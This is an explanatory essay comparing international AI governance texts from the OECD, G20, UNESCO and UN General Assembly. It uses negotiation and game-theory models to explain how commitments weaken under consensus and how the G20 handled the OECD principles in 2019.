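# Which AI Safety Commitments Survive When Principles Move from National to Multilateral Agreements

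## The agreements compared and the bodies that wrote them

Since 2019 governments have agreed international texts on how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Many of the best known come from four bodies: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market democracies; the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies that includes China, India and Russia; UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; and the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. The texts overlap heavily. Most cover transparency, safety or responsibility for harm, and a few cover military use.

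Many of the same governments had already written on these subjects at home, in strategies, guidelines and statutes, before negotiating over them again with foreign partners. Negotiators copied some clauses whole and strengthened a few, so a commitment does not necessarily weaken with each new round. Testing whether it did means comparing successive texts, and the comparison is hard to interpret without knowing who took part in the negotiations, what it took to block a sentence, and who wrote and revised the working draft.

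The AI texts of all four bodies are soft law, which means they state internationally agreed rules or principles without making them legally binding. A government that ignores one may still face political consequences, and a parliament may later turn the same words into binding law.

### The OECD

The OECD has 38 member countries. Most are European; the others include the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea and Australia. China, India, Russia and Brazil are not members. All 38 members sit on the OECD's governing Council. The *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* gives each member one vote and requires the Council to act "by mutual agreement of all the Members". Under this consensus rule, a text passes only if no participating state formally objects. A member that dislikes a text can abstain instead of blocking it, and the text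 then applies only to the other members.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) carries a political commitment and an expectation that the countries adhering to it "will do their best to implement" it. It is not binding, unlike the OECD acts called Decisions, which bind members. Non-members may also adhere to the Recommendation.

An expert group wrote the first version of the OECD's AI recommendation. In May 2018 a committee of national officials, now called the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to set up the group, which came to include more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, civil society, academia and the technical community. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's paper into a draft recommendation and approved it in March, and the OECD Council adopted it on 22 May 2019.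 Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how states run AI negotiations, reports that South Korea chaired both the expert group and the committee. A government representative at the OECD, speaking anonymously, told Natorski that the chairman had steered the debate towards a framework the United States could accept.

### The G20

The G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which has been a member since January 2024, according to the Global Summitry Project's *About the G20*. It has no charter, founding treaty or permanent secretariat, according to the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), which assesses the forum's first full cycle of presidencies. The German Finance Ministry's *G20 Finance Track Documents* states that the G20 is therefore not an international organisation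 and that its decisions have political influence but no legal force.

Members decide by consensus, on an equal footing. There is no secretariat, so the country holding that year's presidency drafts the texts and sets the agenda. A "troika" of the previous, current and incoming presidencies is supposed to provide some continuity.

In practice, "consensus" has meant different things. When members cannot agree, the host may publish a chair's statement, which reports the meeting on the chair's authority. A footnote to the G20's finance *Chair's Statement* (2026) records that every member present agreed except China, which objected to four paragraphs. South Africa, which held the presidency in 2025, issued chair's statements from its two meetings on digital policy and AI, the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025) and the AI task force's *Chair's Statement* (G20, 2025).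 The United States stayed away from the leaders' summit in Johannesburg that November, and both it and Argentina declined to endorse the declaration. South Africa declared it adopted by "sufficient consensus", a term that *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means* (Gu, 2025) describes as South Africa's own invention and a break with the tradition of unanimity.

The United States took over the presidency for 2026 and excluded South Africa from the year's meetings, which also disrupted the troika, as the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* points out. Technology ministers met at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) reports full agreement on two G20 texts, the *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) and *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ministers also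 issued a text on skills and jobs, the G20's *AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026). All three texts are written on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". The agreement therefore covers only the members present, and there was one fewer potential objector than for the G20's 2019 text. Leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and the invitation list described in The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) again omits South Africa.

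### UNESCO

Almost every country belongs to UNESCO, though the United States was not a member in 2021 and followed the AI negotiations as an observer. UNESCO's constitution lets the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, adopt a recommendation by majority vote, but states negotiated the non-binding AI recommendation by consensus.

UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes how responsibility for drafting the text changed several times. The General Conference asked for the text in November 2019. In March 2020 the director-general appointed 24 independent experts, who produced a first version by May and revised it after public consultations that summer. Governments received the draft in September, 48 member states sent comments, and UNESCO staff incorporated them in January and February 2021.

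States began negotiating with each other only after that. Government-nominated experts from 102 member states met online from 26 to 30 April 2021, got through a very small part of the text, and met again from 21 to 25 June. Between the two sessions, a working group open to all members spent more than 40 hours over 12 days on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. The General Conference adopted the result in November 2021. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, gives the date as 24 November.

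At UNESCO, consensus among a hundred states did not give each of them a veto over every phrase. The chairman allowed only substantive amendments that were highly important to the country proposing them, and delegates often withdrew proposals that nobody else supported. In one case, Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data. A large majority refused, partly because the negotiators had an understanding "not to weaken the text", and Russia settled for having its concern noted in the report. A lone objector was under a good deal of pressure to give way, so a large membership does not guarantee a weak text.

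### The UN General Assembly

The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each. Under the UN Charter, it decides by majority, or by a two-thirds majority on important questions. Its resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations to states. Sponsors usually try for adoption without a vote. Any dissatisfied member can request a vote to show that support is not unanimous, but it cannot block the text alone.

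Who drafts a text depends on what kind of text it is. A state can sponsor its own draft resolution and gather supporters, as the United States did in March 2024 and China did that July. For larger negotiations, two states act as co-facilitators and manage a shared draft. Sweden and Zambia did this for the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a broad agreement on digital policy with a part on AI. They published a zero draft, the UN's name for a first negotiating text, and then three revisions, Rev 1 to Rev 3. The compact passed in September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future, despite what Natorski describes as a last-minute attempt to stop it by Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria.

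The Assembly has voted on military subjects. A sponsor who expects a vote can keep a clause that a few governments strongly oppose and accept some votes against the text. At the G20, those governments might block the whole text over the same clause.

### Which states take part in most of the talks

Natorski finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant AI negotiations but does not list them. Membership is a rough guide to which states these are. Eleven countries belong to both the OECD and the G20: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but the United States were also UNESCO members in 2021. These governments could carry wording and objections from one forum to the next. China, India and Russia had no vote on the OECD text and took up its principles at the G20,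 after the text was finished.

Countries with a seat in these bodies do not all have equal influence. Natorski credits Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea, the Netherlands and France with launching many of the newer initiatives, and finds Russia and Iran among the most consistent opponents at the UN and UNESCO. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the United Kingdom and the United States as dominating the discussion, with a "glaring absence" of leadership from the Global Majority, roughly the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It also describes a change coming from India's hosting of an AI summit and the Brazilian and South African presidencies of the G20.

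### The main texts, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Text | Body | How it passed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | OECD | Council adopted it | OECD |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 | Leaders welcomed them at Osaka | OECD |
| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | UNESCO | General Conference adopted it | Digital Policy Alert |
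| 8 November 2023 | First revision of the OECD Recommendation (definition of an AI system) | OECD | Council adopted it | OECD |
| 22 December 2023 | Resolution 78/241, lethal autonomous weapons systems | General Assembly | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions | Natorski |
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, safe, secure and trustworthy AI | General Assembly | Without a vote | Natorski |
| 3 May 2024 | Second revision of the OECD Recommendation | OECD | Council adopted it | OECD |
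| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, AI capacity-building | General Assembly | Without a vote | Natorski |
| 22 September 2024 | Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact | General Assembly | Without a vote | Natorski |
| 2 December 2024 | Resolution 79/62, lethal autonomous weapons systems | General Assembly | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions | Natorski |
| 24 December 2024 | Resolution 79/239, AI in the military domain | General Assembly | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions | Natorski |
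| 29 September 2025 | Digital Economy Working Group statement | G20 | Chair's statement | G20 |
| 30 September 2025 | AI task force statement | G20 | Chair's statement | G20 |
| November 2025 | Johannesburg leaders' declaration | G20 | "Sufficient consensus", without the United States and Argentina | Gu |
| 2 September 2026 | Innovation Ministerial Statement and Carolina Principles | G20 | Consensus of ministers present | U.S. Department of Commerce |
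| 2 September 2026 | AI Prosperity Objectives | G20 | Ministers present issued them | G20 |

### How a clause weakens while its subject stays

If negotiators delete a commitment, its supporters will notice. They can weaken it less noticeably in at least six ways, all of which keep its subject in the text. To take an invented example, a national law might say, "Developers shall compensate people harmed by their AI systems." This clause creates liability, a legal duty to pay for harm. The variations on it below are also invented.

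The simplest change is to replace "shall" with "should". "Developers should compensate people harmed by their AI systems" is advice rather than a duty, and a developer can satisfy "should consider compensating" without paying anyone. A subtler edit keeps "shall" but replaces "compensate": "Developers shall be accountable to people harmed by their AI systems." Accountability is a duty to answer for how a system works, and it need not include payment. Both kinds of wording are common in real texts. The OECD recommendation says that AI actors "should be accountable" and that governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research.

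A qualifier is a phrase that lets a state or company do less than a commitment would otherwise require. If a text says "Developers shall, where feasible, compensate people harmed by their AI systems", the developer will judge what is feasible, at least at first, unless the text names someone else. The OECD asks for plain explanations of an AI system's output "where feasible and useful". Some qualifiers have genuine technical reasons, but they still lower the requirement.

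Negotiators can also change who has to act. A clause such as "States shall encourage developers to compensate people harmed by their AI systems" places no obligation on developers, and a government can comply by publishing a leaflet that recommends compensation.

A scope exclusion states that an agreement does not apply to some subject, but leaves the duty at full strength for everything else: "Developers shall compensate people harmed by their AI systems, except systems for national defence." In real agreements, the exception is often in a separate article on scope, many pages from the clause it limits, so a reader comparing only the compensation clauses would miss it.

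The fifth method is to move the clause. International texts usually open with a preamble, which gives reasons, followed by operative paragraphs, which state what the parties will do. A preamble clause such as "Recognising the importance of compensating people harmed by AI systems" doesn't require anyone to do anything. Moving a clause can also be harmless. In 2024 the OECD moved its text on traceability and risk management to the principle on accountability, where it fit better, and expanded the text.

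Finally, negotiators can leave the clause unchanged but endorse the whole document less firmly. If the original sentence is in an annex, ministers may "adopt" the annex, "welcome" it or merely "take note of" it. Taking note commits them to little more than having seen it. A comparison therefore has to include the sentence endorsing the text, such as the one in which G20 leaders "welcomed" their AI principles in 2019.

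The methods combine easily. "States are encouraged to consider, where appropriate, ways for developers to compensate people harmed by civilian AI systems" is still about compensation, and a keyword search would find it, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

### Five outcomes

Five words describe what happened to a clause between an earlier text and a later one:

- Kept: the later text asks the same thing of the same actors in the same cases, even if the phrasing differs.
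- Weakened: the subject remains, but some state or company may now do less.
- Moved: the content reappears in another part of the text or in another document.
- Removed: no clause on the subject remains.
- Strengthened: the later text asks for more, covers more cases or drops a qualifier. The invented clause would grow stronger if it also required developers to carry insurance.

A clause can have two labels. The compensation duty that ends up in a preamble has both moved and weakened, while the OECD's text on risk management moved and, to the extent that the new wording calls for more, became stronger. The label also depends on which earlier text the clause is compared with. A clause may be weaker than the experts' draft but stronger than anything the same governments had agreed before, so a label means little unless both texts are identified.

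### The limits of comparing texts

Twenty-four independent experts wrote UNESCO's first draft, and the OECD's expert group included companies and trade unions. No government had accepted their wording, so a commitment that was weakened or dropped between the expert draft and the final text does not show that any government retreated. It is more reliable to compare two texts that the same states approved, or a state's own law with the agreement it later joined.

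Many drafts are also unavailable. The Global Digital Compact is unusual in having its zero draft and revisions on a public page. G20 drafts are usually confidential, and when the South African G20 Presidency recommended an online archive, it proposed public access to final documents and "a secure area for draft texts". The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation, negotiated a binding AI convention that it opened for signature in 2024. Natorski reports that states held the most sensitive stage of the negotiations behind closed doors at the request of the United States. Some concessions never appear in a draft. If the OECD's chairman did steer the text towards what the United States could accept, part of the bargaining took place before there were drafts to compare.

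Even a full set of drafts does not show who caused a change. UNESCO's staff merged the comments of 48 governments in two months, and the resulting text does not show whose comments prevailed. The rapporteur's report helps only partly, because it names governments mainly when they lost an argument and wanted their position recorded, which is why Russia and Iran appear so often. The report tends to be vaguer about objections that succeeded. For example, the negotiators removed language calling access to information a "right", but the report identifies those who resisted it only as "some Member States". Named objections are therefore a better guide to which governments lost arguments than to which ones influenced the text.

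The scope of a clause can also change while its wording stays the same. When the OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, it made clear that the recommendation covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. Someone comparing only the principles would count every one of them as kept.

Strong wording also does not establish depth, which is how far an agreement requires a state to do something it would not have done anyway. A government whose courts already award damages for harm from AI systems could sign the "shall" version of the invented compensation clause and change nothing. A government without such a law might need new legislation to follow even the "should" version.

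## Why agreements tend to weaken as more states join

Under consensus, the government that wants the least from an agreement decides how much everyone promises. Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 study of fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) quotes his conclusion that parties can adopt only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" when all the significant parties must agree and they consider each measure purely on its own merits.

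A state's acceptance limit is the strongest version of a clause that it will agree to. A clause on safety testing, for example, could be scored from 0 (no commitment) to 1 (compulsory independent testing before any release). If four governments have limits of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the strongest version all four will accept is 0.2. Adding a fifth government may lower that figure but cannot raise it.

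To illustrate how fast the lowest limit might fall as states join, suppose each state's limit is a random number, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that all n limits exceed x is (1 − x)ⁿ, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an expected minimum of 1/(n + 1). That is 0.125 for seven states, 0.048 for 20 and 0.005 for all 193 UN members, so under these assumptions a text that all of them accept has almost no content.

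This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The minimum approaches zero only because some states might accept nothing. If every government would accept at least 0.5, the expected minimum among 193 governments is 0.503, and the number of members hardly matters.

The assumption that states set their limits independently is just as doubtful, because governments read the same expert reports, hear from the same companies and coordinate with their allies. Twenty-two of the OECD's 38 members also belong to the European Union. If those 22 shared one limit, the OECD would have 17 separate limits instead of 38, and the expected minimum would rise from 0.026 to 0.056. If all states shared one limit, the expected minimum would be 0.5 regardless of how many joined.

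Predictions based only on the number of members can even get the direction of change wrong. The G20 has fewer members than the OECD, so if states' limits were random, a clause should get stronger when it moves from the OECD to the G20. The identity of the members matters more. China, India and Russia belong only to the G20, and on some subjects one of them may want a weaker clause than any OECD member does. On other subjects the most reluctant government may be the United States, which belongs to both, and in that case the move should change little.

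In 1998, Underdal narrowed his claim, arguing that only "pivotal" states, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. Which states are pivotal depends on the subject. An agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, could lose most of the UN's members and still cover nearly all the developers, but it would need both the United States and China.

### What happens when states can stay out

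In Underdal's account, the members are fixed and the terms are weakened until all of them accept. The economist Scott Barrett studied the opposite case, in which members set ambitious terms and any state can leave. No outside authority can enforce such an agreement, so it has to be "self-enforcing", meaning that each member must do at least as well inside it as outside. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett concluded that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

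One common version of the model, which appears in *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions*, needs only a little algebra. There are n identical states. Each chooses an effort q, such as how much pollution to cut, and everyone benefits from the total effort Q. A state's payoff is

bQ − (c/2)q²

where b is the benefit to each state from one unit of anyone's effort, and c sets how steeply the cost of effort rises.

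A state acting alone ignores the benefit to other states, so it raises its effort only until one more unit costs as much as it benefits that state, at q = b/c. Members of a coalition of k states also count each other's benefits, so each chooses kb/c.

A member that leaves saves money because its effort drops from kb/c to b/c. But it also loses some benefit, because the k − 1 remaining states each cut back by b/c as well, now that they have one fewer partner's benefit to consider. Total effort therefore falls by 2(k − 1)b/c. In units of b²/c, the leaver loses 2(k − 1) in benefits and saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs.

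| Members before one leaves | Benefit the leaver loses | Cost the leaver saves | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Staying |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | No difference |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 | Leaving |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | Leaving |

A member does at least as well by staying as by leaving only if 2(k − 1) is at least (k² − 1)/2, which simplifies to k ≤ 3. A coalition of more than three states is therefore unstable, whatever the values of b and c. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) explains that these values don't matter because a higher benefit makes members promise more, so the reward for staying and the saving from leaving grow in proportion.

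With 20 states and b = c = 1, total effort is 20 without any agreement. The stable coalition has three members making three units each, and the 17 outsiders make one each, for a total of 26. If all 20 states cooperated fully, each would make 20 units, for a total of 400, and have a payoff of 200, compared with 19.5 under no agreement. But a single state that left the full coalition would get 361.5, so the coalition would unravel.

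Real agreements have many more than three members. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries. The number three comes from the shape of the cost and benefit curves. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a different version of the model and found that the sustainable number depends on the problem, with three countries too many for some problems and 200 still a "small" group for others.

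Another explanation is that modest terms can keep a larger coalition stable. In Harstad's model, members give each other's benefits a weight w between 0 and 1 when they set their commitments, with w = 1 meaning full cooperation within the coalition. The largest stable coalition has 1 + 2/w members, which is three at w = 1 and five at w = 0.5. At a weight of about 0.105, all 20 states in the example can belong. Each then makes three units of effort instead of 20, for a total of 60. That is 15 percent of what full cooperation among all 20 would deliver but more than twice what the ambitious coalition of three achieves, so an agreement with weaker terms can do more good overall.

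How far this applies to AI depends on who benefits from a commitment. A government that stops the release of a dangerous system protects people everywhere but bears the burden alone, much as in the model. A rule that companies must tell users when they are talking to a machine mainly helps users in the country where it applies, so a government has its own reasons to adopt such a rule and gains little by leaving it to others.

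### Why promises that states keep tend to be small

Some scholars of international law are encouraged that states mostly comply with their treaties, even without punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that this proves little, because states choose which treaties to write. They compared relying on compliance rates to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before if it has switched to easier music.

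The music's difficulty corresponds to a treaty's depth, meaning how far it asks states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their view, most treaties ask for only modest departures, so states would gain very little by cheating, hardly any do, and punishment is rarely needed.

Their tariff example shows how the need for enforcement limits how deep an agreement can go. Without a treaty, two countries would each charge 100 percent tariffs. With one, each can punish cheating by suspending cooperation for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threatened punishment of only two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of ending cooperation forever supports a cut of only about 37 percent. Different assumptions, such as how much the countries value the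 future, would change the exact figures but not the finding that deeper cuts need longer punishments.

A non-binding AI agreement sets no punishment for violations. By this reasoning, its depth should be close to zero, except to the extent that governments fear embarrassment or losing partners' cooperation on other issues.

Downs and colleagues also suggested why large agreements tend to be shallow. States that can keep demanding promises may prefer to leave out those that can't, so that they can make and enforce deeper commitments among themselves. But they said they did not know whether states must choose between depth and breadth.

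*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three authors, extends the idea and recommends starting with a small, committed group. Suppose 11 states, ranked from most to least cooperative, could join an agreement whose members choose one binding policy by simple majority. If all 11 join at the start, they settle on what the sixth state wants. If only the five most cooperative join, they settle on what the third wants. The founders can then admit other states as those states become willing to accept stricter terms.

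Trade agreements offer some support for this. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization, both did the most for trade when they had the fewest members, and that the effect faded as more countries joined. But the world economy had changed by the time later members joined, so growing membership may not be the whole reason.

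### Hard bargaining over deals that last

Before states can enforce a deal, they have to agree on one, and they usually disagree about which. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models both problems together. Two states can choose between two deals, both better than no deal. Each holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives in. They then enter a second phase, in which each is tempted to cheat and the other can retaliate by ending cooperation.

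Theorists had long argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for years, because retaliation then hurts more. Fearon accepted this for the second phase, enforcement, but argued that a long future makes agreement harder in the first phase, bargaining. A state that will live with a deal for decades has a lot to gain from getting the better version and loses relatively little by waiting another year.

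If x and y measure the two deals on a scale from 0 to 1, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without cooperation, and r is the yearly rate at which both discount the future, the expected delay in a drawn-out dispute is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

If the deals are 0.5 apart and each state loses 0.25 a year, the expected delay is ten years at a discount rate of 5 percent and 50 years at 1 percent. The formula isn't suitable for forecasting a real negotiation, but it explains why governments might fight hardest over wording they expect to last. For example, they have more reason to dispute a definition of an AI system that later laws will borrow than a sentence in this year's communiqué.

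If neither deal is enforceable, both states expect cheating whichever one they sign, so it doesn't matter to them which one they get. A state may as well hold out forever or concede everything at once, since it doesn't intend to do what it agrees to. Fearon concluded that states will not negotiate seriously over such deals.

### Parliaments and the choice of soft law

Governments also need domestic support for the agreements they negotiate. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiation as a game at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with the legislators, agencies and interest groups whose support a deal needs. He called the deals that would win enough support at home a country's "win-set". An international agreement has to fall inside every participant's win-set, so each new participant may narrow the range of possible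 deals.

A small win-set is also useful in bargaining. An American negotiator can ask other states for concessions on the grounds that a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Those states can't easily tell a real constraint from an excuse, so a negotiator may win more concessions by claiming to have little freedom to compromise.

Governments sometimes lower their ambitions in advance. Hug and Koenig (2002) describe how carefully European governments handled the EU's 1997 Amsterdam Treaty after the difficult ratification of the Maastricht Treaty. Amsterdam passed smoothly, and Hug and Koenig think this was probably partly because it was much less ambitious.

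Most soft law never goes to a parliament for ratification, so ministers can promise things in it that they could not get through as a treaty. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe its other advantages in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They use "soft" more broadly than "non-binding", to describe law that is weak on any of three features: how far the text binds, how precise it is, and whether it gives a court or other third party the power to interpret and enforce it.

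In their account, states choose softer forms because these are quicker to negotiate and require giving up less sovereignty. Soft law also lets governments act before they know how a problem will develop, and it makes compromise easier between states with different interests. These reasons apply well to AI, since a government that can't predict what AI systems will do in three years has good reason to avoid a precise and binding promise about them.

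States can give up legal force to keep stronger content. Negotiators may keep a demanding sentence on human oversight in a declaration because nobody can take a government to court over it. Governments then weaken the agreement when they choose the type of document, before anyone drafts a clause, so comparing the wording alone will not reveal this.

### Ways around the least willing state

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, challenged the idea that adding members must make an agreement weaker. He showed that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members adopt the same policy, as the 11 states in the voting example do. Oddly, this assumption also means that if the policy is a level of pollution, the two keenest of the five founders could pollute more than they did before and still comply.

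In Gilligan's own model, a proposer offers each invited state its own level of commitment, and the deal passes if all accept. A reluctant state can take an easier target without lowering anyone else's, and its joining may even make the others willing to do more. The climate and ozone agreements of the 1980s and 1990s worked partly this way. Gilligan also points to the GATT, whose founders invited states widely in 1947 and admitted some of the world's most protectionist countries.

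AI principles usually apply the same wording to every state, so they rarely set different levels of commitment for different states. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" do let the level vary, but they are a poor substitute because each government picks its own level and no one writes it down. In Gilligan's model, states negotiate their levels and make them public, so partners can tell who has fallen short.

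Side payments can also win over a reluctant state. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of a European directive on pollution from large power plants, which needed unanimity in the 1980s. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone and gave in. In AI negotiations, the obvious things to offer poorer countries are computing power, training and technical help. It is less obvious what anyone could offer the United States or China for accepting limits on their own developers.

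Linking issues works on the same principle. Underdal's law assumes that states judge a measure on its own merits, but a G20 declaration covers debt, trade, energy and much else, and a government may accept a paragraph on AI to protect one on finance. Harstad considers market access one of the few rewards available for joining climate agreements. But with linkage, a dispute about another issue can also block a good AI clause.

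Voting affects the numbers most. If the limits are again random, a clause that needs only a majority will settle near the middle of the range, however many states take part.

| States | Consensus | Two-thirds majority | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.333 | 0.476 |
| 193 | 0.005 | 0.335 | 0.500 |

Few international bodies take advantage of this. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, the formal rules called for unanimity or consensus in 47 percent of cases, but in practice states used one or the other in 79 percent. The General Assembly can vote, but outvoted states may ignore its recommendations, and they may be the states whose behaviour the clause was meant to change.

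An opt-out, such as the OECD's abstention rule, lets an unwilling state stand aside so that the others can go ahead. A scope exclusion similarly leaves out a subject instead of a state. Small groups can also proceed separately. In *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions*, several coalitions of two or three states can last side by side, provided the states care enough about the future and each coalition punishes its own members that cheat. In the paper's 20-state example, six coalitions of three and one of two would produce a total effort of 58, compared with 26 for a single coalition. Willing states have gone ahead without reluctant ones before, as when a group of them negotiated the landmine treaty outside the usual consensus forum.

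A consensus rule can also protect a strong text once it exists. If a failed negotiation leaves the old rules in place, the state that most wants strong rules can veto any attempt to weaken them. Hovi and Sprinz describe a British attempt in 1996 and 1997 to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice, which failed because treaty changes needed unanimity. Britain could equally have blocked an expansion of those powers, since the unanimity rule protected the existing arrangement from change in either direction.

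They also show that the order of proposals matters. Suppose one state wants a strong reform and another wants a weak one, but both prefer either reform to nothing. If the weak reform comes up first, the state that wants the strong one can veto it, knowing that the other will accept the strong reform rather than get nothing. If the strong reform comes up first, the state that wants the weak one can veto it and get the weak one instead. Whoever sets the agenda therefore has some influence over how strong the agreement is, even when every member has a veto.

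### Predictions for AI texts

These theories disagree in places, but together they give the comparison of AI texts something definite to test:

- A clause should weaken when it reaches a negotiation with a government more reluctant than any at the previous one. Extra members who are happy with the clause should make no difference.
- Clauses that demand costly changes, such as restraint in military use or a duty to pay compensation, should fare worse than clauses describing what most governments already do. If so, a high survival rate says little about depth.
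- As the range of states widens, negotiators should add qualifiers and scope exclusions more often than they delete a subject altogether. These let a reluctant government sign without forcing the others to drop the topic.
- Where a body can vote, strong clauses should survive along with a record of who opposed them. Under consensus, the same clauses should weaken or disappear.
- Revisions of an existing consensus text should mostly keep or strengthen its clauses. A new text in a different forum is more exposed, because a government there can refuse to repeat the old wording without having to repeal it.
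- A binding AI treaty should attract few parties or contain shallow terms, unless it gives states some separate reason to join.

Fearon's unenforceable case supports a rival prediction. If governments can ignore an AI text without consequences, they have no reason to spend effort weakening it, and negotiators can copy demanding clauses whole. Fearon's model doesn't settle whether a state would concede or hold out, but in practice blocking a summit declaration is embarrassing, which makes conceding more likely. On this view, the clauses governments fight over should be the ones they expect to become law or be cited against them.

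Delegates at UNESCO argued over many amendments, which suggests that they did not all think the wording had no consequences, although some may have been performing for an audience at home. A better test is to follow the same governments from a non-binding text to a binding one. If a government accepts a duty in a G20 declaration and then resists the same duty in the Council of Europe's convention, the most likely explanation is that it accepted the duty the first time because the declaration did not bind it.

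## What the G20 did with the OECD principles, 2019 to 2026

G20 ministers agreed on a set of AI principles in Tsukuba, Japan, on 9 June 2019, 18 days after the OECD adopted its recommendation. They took almost every word from the OECD. The G20's membership had hardly changed by September 2026, when its ministers agreed at Chapel Hill on three texts covering AI and other new technologies, none of which repeats the 2019 principles.

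### What the ministers copied and what they left out

The core of the OECD text is ten numbered items. Section 1 has five principles for the people and organisations that build or use AI, on inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. Section 2 has five recommendations for governments, on research funding, digital infrastructure, regulation, jobs and skills, and international cooperation. The G20 (2019) reproduced all ten in an annex, with a footnote crediting the OECD.

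The two versions of these items differ only in spelling and punctuation. "Human-centred" became "human-centered", "labour" became "labor" and "interdisciplinary" gained a hyphen. The ministers kept the clause most likely to trouble some of them, that AI actors "should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The OECD's 2020 edition of the recommendation lists 13 of the G20's 19 countries as adherents (the 11 OECD members, plus Argentina and Brazil). The other six, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, had not made this commitment at the OECD but accepted the clause as written.

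The ministers left out nearly everything around the ten items.

| Part of the OECD text | G20 annex | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble of 11 clauses | Absent | Removed |
| Definitions of five terms | Absent | Removed |
| Wording of the five principles | Same | Kept |
| Adherents should "promote and implement" the principles | The G20 "supports" them | Weakened |
| Wording of the five recommendations | Same | Kept |
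| Adherents should implement the recommendations | The G20 "takes note of" them | Weakened |
| A committee monitors progress and reports within five years | Absent | Removed |

The preamble cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and states that AI has implications for democracy. It also states that existing laws already apply to AI but that governments may also need to develop new approaches, a question that came up again in 2026.

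The G20 annex leaves out the OECD's definitions, which makes it vague about who has to act. The OECD defines "AI actors" as those who "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", including organisations that deploy or operate a system. The annex says that AI actors should be accountable but not who they are, so a government could decide that a hospital using a diagnostic system is not one of them. But the omission also meant that the G20 had no outdated definition to correct when the OECD rewrote its definition of an AI system in 2023.

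The G20 has no secretariat, so it would have struggled to keep the clause on monitoring. But the ministers could have recommended that their own governments implement the principles, as the OECD had done.

### Why "supports" and "takes note of" matter

The annex opens by stating that the G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1, which set out duties for AI actors and other "stakeholders", and "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2, which are addressed to governments. The ministers therefore endorsed duties that fall mostly on others more strongly than those that fall on governments. Section 1 still covers some of what governments do, because a government that runs its own AI systems is an AI actor under the OECD's definition.

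This only partly fits the prediction drawn from Fearon's model, that governments won't bother to weaken a text they can ignore. The G20 governments left demanding words alone, but if they had thought the annex would have no consequences, they would have had no reason to give Section 2 a weaker endorsement. Lack of time could also explain what they did, since changing one verb is much quicker than renegotiating ten items. However, the OECD's committee had approved its final draft in March, so G20 officials may have had more than 18 days to study it.

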